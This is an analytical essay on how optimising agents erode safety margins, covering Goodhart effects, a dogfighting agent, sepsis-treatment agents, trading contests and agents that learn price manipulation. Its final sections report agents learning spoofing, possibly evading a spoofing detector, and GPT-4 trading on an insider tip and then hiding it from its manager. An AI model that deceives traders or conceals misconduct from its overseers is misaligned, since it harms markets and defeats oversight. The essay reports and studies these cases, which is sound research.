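In the paper's worked example, the attributes are a website's advertising revenue, the quality of its users' engagement, the variety of its content and the well-being of its community. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and the total value is their sum. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers score only revenue and engagement, the agent ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The same happened whichever two attributes the designers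 scored.

How bad the outcome is depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. The paper notes that reaching the minimum may not be a bad outcome, but for a following gap, the minimum is contact with the car in front. The paper also proves, in a second theorem, that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and if going to extremes in any direction is always either impossible or undesirable.

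### Where the argument fails

The most important exception is a margin that helps the score. A car scored partly on smooth braking may keep a long gap without being told to, because the gap gives it time to slow gently. Lockheed's tests included a mild example, in which the conservative shooter beat a very aggressive opponent more often than the aggressive shooter did. Some of an expert's caution may be good tactics, which training should preserve, but training will not preserve caution that protects against something the score leaves out.

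A designer may also stop training before the agent has used up the margin. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that when an agent optimises a stand-in for what its designer wants, the true reward commonly rises and then falls. A designer who can put a limit on how far the stand-in and the true reward differ can calculate when to stop training before the fall. Stopping then may give up real benefit, because most of the true rewards the designer considers possible would have kept rising.

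Limited ability has the same effect as stopping early. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They give conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe and extraordinary competence leads to disaster. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If it acted at random, it would struggle to write a change the engineers would accept, let alone cause a serious failure. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce something valuable.

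The theorems concern systems far more capable than Falco, but the AlphaDogfight Trials showed the same pattern on a small scale. The agents in the first trial flew too badly for anybody to worry about their tactics, but nine months later Falco was good enough to gain from very close passes. A developer who sees a weak agent keep its distance in testing therefore learns little about what a stronger one will do.

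The shape of a reward can protect a margin by accident, as it apparently did when Lockheed's agent broke off its attacks early. A small change to the reward might have removed that habit without anybody noticing.

### People drift too

These arguments also apply to work done by people. Rasmussen described work as taking place within three boundaries. The firm fails financially beyond the first, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and an accident may happen beyond the third. Managers press for efficiency and staff look for ways to save effort, and together these pressures push work towards the accident boundary.

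People use up the margin by something like trial and error. They constantly vary how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. They keep shortcuts that save money or time because the benefit is obvious, but they seldom see the effect on safety. A safety campaign can counter this, but only while it lasts.

Giving people a wider margin may not help, because they may use it up. Rasmussen cited studies of anti-lock brakes in which drivers compensated for the improvement. The theory of risk homeostasis holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive constant. Rasmussen preferred to say that people are guided by how close they feel to losing control.

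His main evidence is notorious accidents, including Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, in which he saw organisations drift towards disaster under pressure to cut costs. He studied these accidents through court reports, which left out organisations that faced the same pressure but kept their margins. The cases are therefore good evidence that drift can come before an accident, but weaker evidence of how often pressure leads to drift.

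Vaughan's *System Effects* follows the process through NASA's two space shuttle disasters. Challenger was lost in 1986 after hot gas damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets, and Columbia was lost in 2003 after insulating foam struck it. Engineers had seen both problems on earlier flights, and everyone at the agency knew about them. People had come to accept as normal something that would once have alarmed them, which Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

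She explains why the warnings did not work. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the fault. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected a repeat, and others became so common that they seemed part of how the shuttle worked. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers sealed the joints with heat-resistant putty, and that NASA came to see the O-rings as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

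The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger, a record that on its own is compatible with losing up to 12% of flights. When NASA declared the shuttle operational after its fourth flight, the record was compatible with losing up to 53%. Engineers also had test results and analysis, so their real uncertainty was presumably smaller, but the safe flights deserved much less weight than they received.

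### What slows people down

Vaughan reports that NASA always halted shuttle flights to repair a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. But an agent trained on a score has no reason to avoid even an obvious danger if the score doesn't penalise it.

Pilots are also afraid of dying, and the Center for Public Integrity notes that the AI had no instinct for self-preservation to hold it back. A pilot who passes 100 feet from another aircraft will probably be frightened into giving the next one more room, but Falco was scored the same for a near miss as for an ordinary pass. People do not always become more cautious after a near miss, though. The shuttle's engineers, for example, were reassured by theirs.

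People also settle for less than the best. In his review of research on organisations, Rasmussen reports that managers stop looking once they find a decision that is good enough. A driver who arrives in reasonable time has little interest in whether a slightly shorter gap would have saved another second. Reinforcement learning searches for that kind of improvement, and an agent can repeat the search billions of times.

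Human drift is also slow. The O-ring and foam problems built up over years, and Vaughan points out that a long build-up gives people more opportunity to step in, though nobody at NASA did. Falco went through its billions of fights in about five weeks, so its developers could have reviewed only a tiny fraction of its behaviour.

The agent is more dependable in one respect, because once training has produced a policy that stays within a limit, the policy doesn't change until somebody retrains it. Falco stayed above the hard deck even when Banger took the last fight to low altitude. By contrast, Vaughan reports that several of NASA's improvements after Challenger had been lost by the time of Columbia, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress.

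## What happened when an algorithm learned to treat sepsis?

Falco's score did not account for collisions. Researchers who trained agents to treat sepsis used a score that is much harder to fault, based mainly on whether the patient survived. One of those agents still learned to change drug doses far more abruptly than doctors do.

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes a patient's organs fail, and by one estimate it causes a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics. Blood pressure often falls dangerously low, so they also raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, and too much fluid can damage them. Decades of research have not settled how much of each a given patient needs, and doctors' practice varies widely.

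### Learning from hospital records

In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced an agent, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It sorts patients into 750 states using 48 measurements, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs already given. Every four hours it recommends one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

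The agent earned 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died. Changes in the patient's condition before then did not affect its score. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend that choice in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics. They point out that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can reduce long-term survival, and that experienced doctors warn juniors against "making the numbers look good". Scoring only survival avoids rewarding the agent for short-term improvements that make patients more likely to die later.

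The AI Clinician learned from doctors' past treatment decisions, because no hospital would let an untrained agent experiment on patients. Its developers trained it on 80% of their records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The agent learned which treatments tended to lead towards survival in each patient state. The developers excluded any step that appeared fewer than five times, to keep the agent close to treatments that doctors used.

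The researchers then tested the agent on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. Its estimated average score was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%.

### What the estimates can and cannot show

Nobody in the test received the agent's treatment. The developers had to estimate how patients would have done under one policy from records of another, a problem known as off-policy evaluation. Their method gives each patient's record a weight. For every decision in the record, it divides the chance that the agent would have chosen the recorded treatment by the chance that doctors would have chosen it, then multiplies the results together:

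weight = (agent's chance ÷ doctors' chance) at decision 1 × the same at decision 2 × …

The agent's estimated score is a weighted average of the patients' scores. Patients count heavily if their doctors happened to treat them as the agent would have, and little otherwise. To keep most weights from falling to zero, the developers assumed that the agent would follow its own advice 99% of the time and do something else 1% of the time.

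Suppose doctors agree with the agent on half of all decisions, and when the agent departs from its own advice, it picks among the other treatments in the same proportions as doctors do. Each disagreement then makes a record count 1/99 as much as an agreement would. The average record in the Boston data contains about 14 decisions. At that length, only one patient in 16,000 would have received treatment that matched the agent's advice at every decision, or about five of the 79,073. The estimate can therefore depend on very few people, and on whatever made their doctors treat them that way.

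Jeter and colleagues, the critics addressed in the reply, used the method to evaluate a policy of giving no drugs to anybody, and it usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues answered that only the healthiest patients go without drugs, so the estimate for that policy leaves out everyone who needed them. They added that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This is a fair answer to the specific charge, but it implies that the method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above doctors when the patients whose treatment matched the policy are unusual. A less obvious mismatch could have inflated the AI Clinician's score too.

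*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises another criticism from 2019, about the sickest patients. Doctors' usual treatments have poor results in this group because so many of the patients die whatever the treatment. If a rare treatment happens to go well a few times, it looks better by comparison, and the agent may learn to recommend it. Requiring a treatment to have been seen at least five times offers limited protection, since five survivals in a row are compatible with a death rate of up to 45%. Komorowski and colleagues report, as evidence of safety, that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, the agent recommended a treatment that doctors had chosen 5% of the time or less.

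The developers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. This is encouraging, but the same pattern could appear if doctors gave unusual doses mainly to patients who were already deteriorating. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and said it needed testing on new patients before doctors could use it.

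### A hazard analysis with guide words

While these disputes were about whether the agent would save more lives, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, asked how an agent of this kind might harm a patient. They adapted an earlier agent rather than the AI Clinician itself. Some of the same researchers had built this earlier agent, which used a neural network in place of the 750 states. It earned 15 points if the patient survived 90 days and lost 15 if not, with smaller rewards along the way for improvements in organ function and in lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when organs lack oxygen.

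Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers carried out the analysis. Their method is based on one chemical engineers use to examine flows through a plant. For each step in a process, the team goes through a fixed list of guide words and asks what would happen if the step went wrong in the way each word suggests. The guide words in this analysis were omission, commission, early, late and incorrect.

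For vasopressors, the team took "omission" to mean that a patient gets no drug, "commission" that a patient gets one unnecessarily, and "late" that the drug is delayed. They left out "early" because researchers still disagree about whether earlier treatment helps. They identified three hazards under "incorrect": the wrong drug, the wrong dose, and a sudden change between one dose and the next. Someone checking doses one at a time could easily miss a sudden change, because each dose may be reasonable for some patient.

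The team then worked backwards through the steps of treatment and listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. They included mechanical faults, such as a kinked line or a failed pump, and human errors, such as a nurse's arithmetic mistake or a doctor failing to check the current dose or accepting the agent's advice too readily. Five causes concerned the agent's design and training, including a reward function that was too coarse, and gave the engineers specific things to change.

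### How often the agent changed doses suddenly

Doctors raise and lower vasopressors gradually. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine, the most common one, within seconds or minutes, so a patient's blood pressure responds quickly to any change in dose. A sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse or cause a stroke or heart attack, and a sharp increase can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

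Jia and colleagues counted how many of 2,160 test patients had at least one change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute between consecutive doses. Doctors usually regard a dose above 0.5 as high and rarely go above 1.0, so a change of more than 0.75 is extreme. The other figures in the table come from an earlier paper on the same agent, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020).

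| Policy | Patients with a sudden change | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 3% (60) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Agent as first trained | 35% (756) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Agent after the repair | 8% (170) | 24% | 8.07 |

The agent as first trained would have changed the dose suddenly for 12 times as many patients as doctors did. Its estimated score was about 50% higher than the doctors' and the highest of the three.

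This failure differs from Falco's because the score does count the harm. The agent loses 15 points if a sudden change kills a patient. But doctors are cautious and seldom make such changes, so the training data contains few examples of the result. Many of those examples probably come from emergencies, when it is hard to separate the effect of the change from the effect of the emergency.

No patient received these doses, so the 35% is not a rate of injury. The agent also made each recommendation for a patient whose condition reflected the doctors' earlier treatment, so its doses might have varied less if the doctors had followed its advice from the start.

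The measure is rough in other ways. The agent chooses among five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between no drug and the top level exceeds 0.75. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a nearly twentyfold increase, but it doesn't count because the difference is only 0.746. The records also divide treatment into four-hour blocks, so a nurse may have gradually made a change that looks sudden in the data. Some of the doctors' 60 cases could be changes of this kind, and a nurse might also make some of the agent's changes gradually.

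### The repair

Jia and colleagues made two changes and retrained the agent. First, they gave it a new input, the change in vasopressor dose relative to the previous one. Second, they added a penalty to the loss function, the quantity that a neural network's training tries to make as small as possible:

penalty = λ₂ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the dose the agent recommends minus the previous dose, and λ₂ sets how much the penalty matters. If the change is 0.75 or less, the penalty is zero. For a jump between no drug and the top level, the penalty is 0.036 × λ₂.

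As printed, this formula's penalty can't guide training. Training adjusts the network in very small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. The network estimates a value for every treatment, and the agent recommends the treatment with the highest value (the argmax). Suppose the estimates are 8.3 for the top dose and 8.0 for no drug. A small adjustment might lower the 8.3 to 8.29, but the top dose would still have the highest value, so V and the penalty would stay the same.

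A programmer can avoid this problem, for example by applying the penalty directly to the estimated value of the penalized dose. Jia and colleagues say in the 2020 paper that the penalty acts on the estimated values, so their program may do something similar, but the formula doesn't show it. If the program followed the formula literally, the improvement must have come from the new input or from chance differences between training runs. They report only the combined effect of the two changes, so readers can't tell whether the penalty contributed. Anyone who wants to reuse the equation should first check how the code handles this step.

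Whatever the cause, sudden changes fell by 77.5%. Jia and colleagues had required the agent to be "close to clinician practice" and judged that it now was. That judgment is generous, since the agent's sudden changes still involved 170 patients, nearly three times the doctors' 60.

The repair also removed about three quarters of the agent's estimated advantage over doctors. If the estimates are right, gradual dosing leads to more deaths, and a hospital would have to ask whether the caution is worth them. But such estimates are weak, so the possibility that much of the advantage never existed deserves at least as much weight. The records can't show which is true.

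### Four dangerous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues reviewed the AI Clinician's safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia had noticed that no fixed rule prevented the agent from making obviously dangerous decisions. Doctors on the team described four such decisions, each an extreme overdose or underdose of fluid or vasopressor, and the team checked how often doctors had made them.

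| Decision | Times the situation arose | Times doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, when blood pressure is low | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Maximum vasopressor, when blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, when blood pressure is low and the patient probably lacks fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Maximum fluid, when blood pressure is normal and the patient already has too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

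Here the original agent was already safer than the doctors. It made fewer dangerous decisions in three of the four situations, and in the third row of the table the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Festor and colleagues put the totals at 21,489 for doctors and 20,079 for the agent, out of 984,269 decisions. (The doctors' four counts add up to 22,489, so their total may contain a misprint.)

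The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each dangerous decision and retrained the agent. They had found by trial and error that it took 30 points to change the agent's behaviour. On the AI Clinician's original scale, survival and death are 200 points apart, so the penalty deters a decision unless that decision seems to raise the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. The penalty also affects the agent more directly than the one in the sepsis agent's loss function, because it changes the rewards for decisions in the training records.

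The total fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' but only 6% below the original agent's, which is a small improvement for decisions that the team considered obviously dangerous. Part of the reason may be that the AI Clinician gives the same advice for every patient in a state, so it can't treat a few patients with very low blood pressure differently from the many in that state whose pressure is acceptable. Forbidding these decisions for individual patients would avoid this problem, but it would also rule them out when a doctor had a good reason.

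Festor and colleagues conclude that the agent became safer without losing much performance, because its estimated score fell only from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' was 0. Those scores are hard to take literally. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives and 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients die, but in the original Boston data, under a fifth had died after 90 days. The retrained agent's score also included deductions for the new penalties, so it was bound to fall somewhat.

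None of the four decisions involves a change from one dose to the next. An agent could avoid them all and still raise or lower vasopressors too suddenly, so the AI Clinician's good result does not contradict the neural-network agent's bad one.

### When doctors had good reasons

The University of York account calls the four decisions "unquestionably dangerous", but doctors made the first one more than half the time when a patient's blood pressure was low. The doctors may have been overworked or careless, or the description of the danger may have been incomplete.

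Festor and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated when the patient had healthier organs, less lactate in the blood and no sedation. They may have judged that an otherwise well patient could tolerate low pressure. Some patients were probably near the end of life, and doctors had stopped trying to raise their blood pressure, although the team had tried to exclude such cases. Doctors also deliberately use vasopressors to push blood pressure above normal after certain brain haemorrhages, so that enough blood gets through narrowed arteries.

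The records do not contain these reasons, so the analysis counts considered decisions and mistakes the same way. This weakens the claim that the agent was safer than doctors, since some of its apparent safety may come from treating patients whom a doctor had rightly left untreated. There is still a case for the penalty, because most patients with very high blood pressure have no reason to receive the maximum dose of a drug that raises it, and doctors gave them that dose only 2.5% of the time.

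The two safety studies also based their margins on different standards. The study of sudden dose changes used what doctors did, including any mistakes they made. The study of four dangerous decisions used what a few doctors said nobody should do, which left out exceptions that doctors at the bedside knew about. An agent can inherit bad habits from the first standard or be too rigid under the second.

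### Would a doctor stop a dangerous dose?

Both teams intended the agent to advise a doctor, who would make the final decision. Jia and colleagues propose that the doctor write down a dose before seeing the agent's recommendation, and then decide. This makes it possible to measure how much the agent influences the doctor.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, tested a similar arrangement with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient. Each doctor treated six cases. In two of them, the AI unsafely recommended a sudden overdose or underdose. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped an unsafe recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion 92% of the time.

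Review by doctors is useful protection, but it would not have been enough for the neural-network agent as first trained. If the agent recommended one sudden change for 35% of patients and doctors let 17% of those changes through, about 6% of patients would still receive one, twice the rate under doctors alone. With the repaired agent, a little over 1% would. This calculation is crude because real doctors are busier than doctors in a simulation and may grow used to accepting the agent's advice.

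The unsafe advice was also meant to be recognisable, and an independent panel of specialists had confirmed that most doctors would consider it inappropriate. Subtler errors would presumably get through more often. Eye-tracking glasses showed that doctors looked longer at the screen with the AI's advice when it was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanation or at the patient's data. In one of each doctor's unsafe cases, an experimenter playing a nurse tried to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors who had stopped the unsafe advice then accepted it.

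Several participants objected that they don't normally prescribe an exact hourly dose. They set a blood pressure target, and the nurse adjusts the drug to reach it. Gradual dosing may therefore be partly the nurses' habit, so a team that consults only doctors could miss some of it.

### Evidence from other medical systems

Trials of simpler systems give mixed evidence about whether success on past records carries over to patients. Jia and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which an algorithm that predicts severe sepsis shortened hospital stays and reduced deaths. Festor and colleagues cite a kidney injury alert that did well on past records but worsened outcomes in real use. Both systems only warn doctors, who still choose the doses, so neither trial tests whether an agent keeps a safety margin when it sets doses.

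A later sepsis project, OVISS, gave its agent a much smaller choice, when to add a second vasopressor for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Patients were less likely to die when their doctors added it at the time the agent would have. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive-care doctors, suggests that such an agent can separate cause from coincidence better than an ordinary study of records, because it can combine many measurements that change over time. But a doctor's unrecorded reason for waiting could still distort the result. Limiting the agent to this choice also makes it safer, because it cannot suddenly change the dose of another drug.

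Language models that act as clinical assistants have a far wider choice, because they can also decide which checks to make. One of the 19 causes in the hazard analysis was a doctor failing to check the current dose. A language model that skipped the same check but happened to recommend the right dose would get full credit on a test that marks only the final answer. The same omission could harm a patient whose current dose is unusual. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, GPT-5 had a nearly perfect success rate but a low rate of following procedure, which is a reason for hospitals to examine a model's steps as well as its answers.

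## What do trading agents do when only profit counts?

A trader's profit doesn't show whether the money came from good judgement or from a large bet that happened to succeed. It also counts money made by deceiving other traders the same as money made honestly. Profit still looks like a complete score because it is what the owner wants and anyone can read it from the account.

### Why traders borrow less than they could

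Leverage means trading with borrowed money. At a leverage of 2, a trader with $10,000 borrows another $10,000 and holds $20,000 of an asset. This doubles both her gains and her losses, so a 50% fall in the asset's price leaves her with nothing.

Another, less obvious cost of leverage is that it increases the loss from price swings. Suppose an asset rises 20% one year and falls 20% the next. Its average return is zero, but $100 invested in it becomes $120 and then $96. If the trader uses a leverage of 2 in both years, the swings are 40%, and her $100 becomes $140 and then $84. Doubling the leverage quadruples the loss, from $4 to $16.

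A standard formula for long-run growth includes this effect:

g(f) = f × m − f² × s² / 2

Here g is the yearly growth of the trader's money and f is her leverage. The asset's expected excess return, m, is what it earns on average beyond the cost of borrowing, and its volatility, s, is the typical size of its yearly swings. The table assumes a volatility of 20%.

| Leverage | Expected return if m is 8% | Growth if m is 8% | Growth if m is only 4% |
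|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 24% | 6% | −6% |
| 4 | 32% | 0% | −16% |

With m at 8%, growth peaks at a leverage of 2, but the expected return keeps rising beyond that because a few very lucky accounts pull up the average. An agent rewarded for its average final balance should therefore borrow as much as it can. If its designer rewarded the logarithm of the balance instead, the agent would do best to maximise growth by stopping at a leverage of 2.

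A careful trader may still stay at 1, because m is an estimate. If m is really 8%, staying at 1 lowers her growth by two percentage points a year. If it is 4%, staying at 1 raises her growth by two points, and if she has no edge, she loses 2% a year instead of 8%. She can't easily find out which is true, because even after 25 years of results averaging 8%, the 95% confidence range for m runs from about zero to 16%.

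Her low leverage is a safety margin against her own errors, like the margins engineers add because their theory may be wrong. A position limit provides a similar margin, however confident she is. It also protects lenders and employers, who may bear losses that her score leaves out.

### Why a short contest favours borrowers

Suppose six traders with no skill compete for two weeks, and only the final ranking matters. Five use a leverage of 1 and the sixth uses 10. If each trades a different asset with 20% volatility and the assets move independently, the sixth trader finishes first about 38% of the time and last about 53% of the time. With equal leverage, each trader would finish first about 17% of the time. Heavy borrowing therefore makes sense for a trader who cares only about coming first, though it would ruin most people who kept it up.

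Alpha Arena, the best-known live contest for language models, had this format. In autumn 2025, the AI research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that the contest lasted just over two weeks and that all the models received the same prompts. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

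| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six lost 30% of their money. A $10,000 account that had all six returns one after another would have shrunk to about $700.

The winner, Qwen3, took large risks. Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* reports that partway through the contest, Qwen3's most successful trade was a bet on bitcoin at a leverage of 20, where a 5% fall wipes out the money behind the bet. Grok, which finished second from last, spent most of the same period betting on Dogecoin at a leverage of 10. These are two trades among many, but they fit the arithmetic that heavy borrowers usually end up near the top or the bottom.

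Nof1 acknowledged the limits of its first season in its post *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. It promised more statistical rigour and more controls in later seasons, and said one aim was to see how the models trade by default.

In the next round, Season 1.5, the models traded American shares from 20 November to 3 December 2025. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that analyses the data, describes several versions of the contest. One forced the models to use high leverage, and another showed them their rank and asked them to come first. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models*, which relies on a post on X, reports that Grok 4.20 turned $10,000 into about $11,060 and was the only model to make a profit. Grok did well in several versions, which is better evidence of skill than one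 good result would be. But all the versions covered the same two weeks of the same market, so one correct view about a few shares could have helped in every version.

In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong (HKU) began a test with better controls. Ten agents traded currencies live with US$100,000 each and the same leverage settings, HKU reports. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* reports that after six weeks Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the best returns and GPT was close to breaking even. DeepSeek, second in the first Alpha Arena, was among the models with substantial losses. Qwen did well in both tests, though they used different markets and probably different model versions.

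### Skill or risk?

These contests can't show that an aggressive agent beats an expert, because all the contestants were AI models. They also provide little evidence about which model is the most skilful. Investors often judge skill by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a trader's average excess return by its volatility. Leverage multiplies both equally, so it can't improve the ratio. The asset in the first table has a ratio of 0.4, so even 25 years of results barely distinguish its return from zero. A trader would need a ratio of about 10 to establish skill with the same confidence in a two-week contest.

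Longer tests on old data would solve that problem for an ordinary trading program, but not for a language model. ThinkAdvisor (2026) explains that when a model is tested on March 2020, its training data already includes what happened that month. The article adds that live contests tend to be short, perhaps because the models mostly lose money.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) deals with this by separating events from before and after the end of each model's training data, and by comparing runs where the agent knows the company's name with runs where it doesn't. It tested agents that traded shares around earnings announcements and after bad news. Its multi-step agents did not significantly outperform simple alternatives such as buying every time. The margins of error were wide, so a small edge is still possible, but the result gives no reason to think the contest winners had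 one.

Language models don't always trade recklessly. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put them in a laboratory market where human participants tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, and their final balances varied less than people's. Their heavy losses in Alpha Arena may therefore be due in large part to its volatile market, easy leverage and short season.

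### Agents that learn to manipulate prices

A trader can also raise profit by breaking rules of conduct. In spoofing, a trader places orders that she means to cancel. For example, a trader who owns some shares might place large orders to buy more at just below the current price. Demand then seems strong, so other traders raise their bids, and she sells to them and cancels her orders.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models the choice between honest trading and spoofing as a small grid. Each square represents a level of investment growth, and a blocked square represents a shortage of willing sellers. The trader can move honestly or use a spoofing move that shifts the block. When both kinds of move cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most squares, and from one square it reached the goal in two stets instead of the four an honest trader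 needed. Spoofing remained in the best policy when it failed half the time, and even when it failed nine times in ten, but dropped out when the cost of a spoofing move was raised from 1 to 4.53 to represent a fine.

The grid can't show that an agent would invent spoofing, because the researchers supplied it as a ready-made move. They also chose a layout in which spoofing could be profitable, and say it might not be in others. The comparison between remedies is the useful result, although the size of the fine applies only within the grid.

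In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) gave a trading program no strategy. The program started with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions, where each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. It tried every list in a simulated market with 900 other traders, kept the most profitable lists, recombined and randomly altered the rest, and repeated this for 1,500 generations. With the best list, the program began by buying heavily, which pushed up the price. Trend-following traders then pushed it further, and the program sold to them at the higher price.

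Mizuta ran the same search on fixed prices that did not respond to the program's trades, as in an ordinary test on historical data. The best list in that test bought while the share was cheap. An agent can't learn to move prices in a simulator where its trades don't affect them, so in this case a more realistic simulator made the misconduct possible. The evidence is thin, however, because Mizuta ran the whole search only once, and every list faced the same traders making the same random choices. The winning list is a sequence of trades fitted to that one market, and nobody could use it in another.

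In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated market where an order 20 times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far. A trader can therefore profit by buying in many small steps, each of which raises the price, and then selling everything at once. After 500 practice rounds, the agent did this. It made a small but statistically significant profit when prices were fairly calm and none when they were very volatile.

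The researchers' published reward formula raises doubt about what the agent learned. It adds the price of each purchase instead of subtracting it. An agent rewarded this way would keep buying even if it had learned nothing about moving prices, and the requirement to finish with no shares would then force the profitable sale at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first, but selling first and buying back at the end can also be profitable in this market. Their program may differ from the formula, but as published, the result is weak evidence that the agent discovered manipulation for itself.

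### Training an agent not to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) provides the best evidence on both the problem and a remedy. Byrd fixed the number of shares the agent could hold, so it could not raise its profit just by making bigger bets. The simulated market had 1,010 other traders. Ten were fast traders who predicted prices from unfilled orders, which made them easy for a spoofer to deceive.

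Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained a neural network to recognise its behaviour from sequences of 20 actions. The network, called the detector, gives a reading from 0 for honest trading to 1 for spoofing. Byrd then trained several agents to maximise profit. One could only buy, sell or wait. Another could also place orders below the current price and cancel them, and nobody told it to spoof. Two more had the same freedom but received guidance from the detector. In one of these, the detector reduced the reward for a profitable sale:

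new reward = reward × (1 − detector reading)

In the other, the detector made suspicious actions less likely when the agent was choosing what to do. The figures are averages for a simulated trading day, and the last column covers the nine fast traders other than the fastest.

| Agent | Detector reading | Agent's profit | Result for each fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to spoof | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
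| Free to spoof | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Guided through its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Guided through its choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The free agent learned to spoof and earned about 150 times as much as the agent that couldn't. It also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects happened when other traders accepted orders it had meant to cancel. Guidance eliminated those losses and cut the detector reading by at least 90%, but it also cut profit by about two thirds.

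Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the last column gives a reason to doubt this. Compared with the agent that couldn't spoof, the guided agents cost each fast trader nearly 50 times as much and made about 50 times the profit. Some of that difference may come from legitimate orders that the restricted agent couldn't place. But the guided agents may also have found a milder way to mislead the same traders, one that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd accepts that guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises, and this detector had learned from a single hand-written program.

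### Language models that trade on a tip

Language models are usually trained on a great deal of text about financial misconduct, which almost certainly includes the fact that insider trading is forbidden. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Scheurer and colleagues that GPT-4 did it anyway when managers pressured it, and then concealed it.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran that experiment with seven open-weight models. Each model manages a firm's portfolio. Public advice is to hold, but the model also has a private tip about a coming merger. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager, and then answers a direct question about whether it knew about the merger. No prompt tells it to use the tip or hide it. The researchers varied the instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and the kind of pressure, and ran each combination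 100 times.

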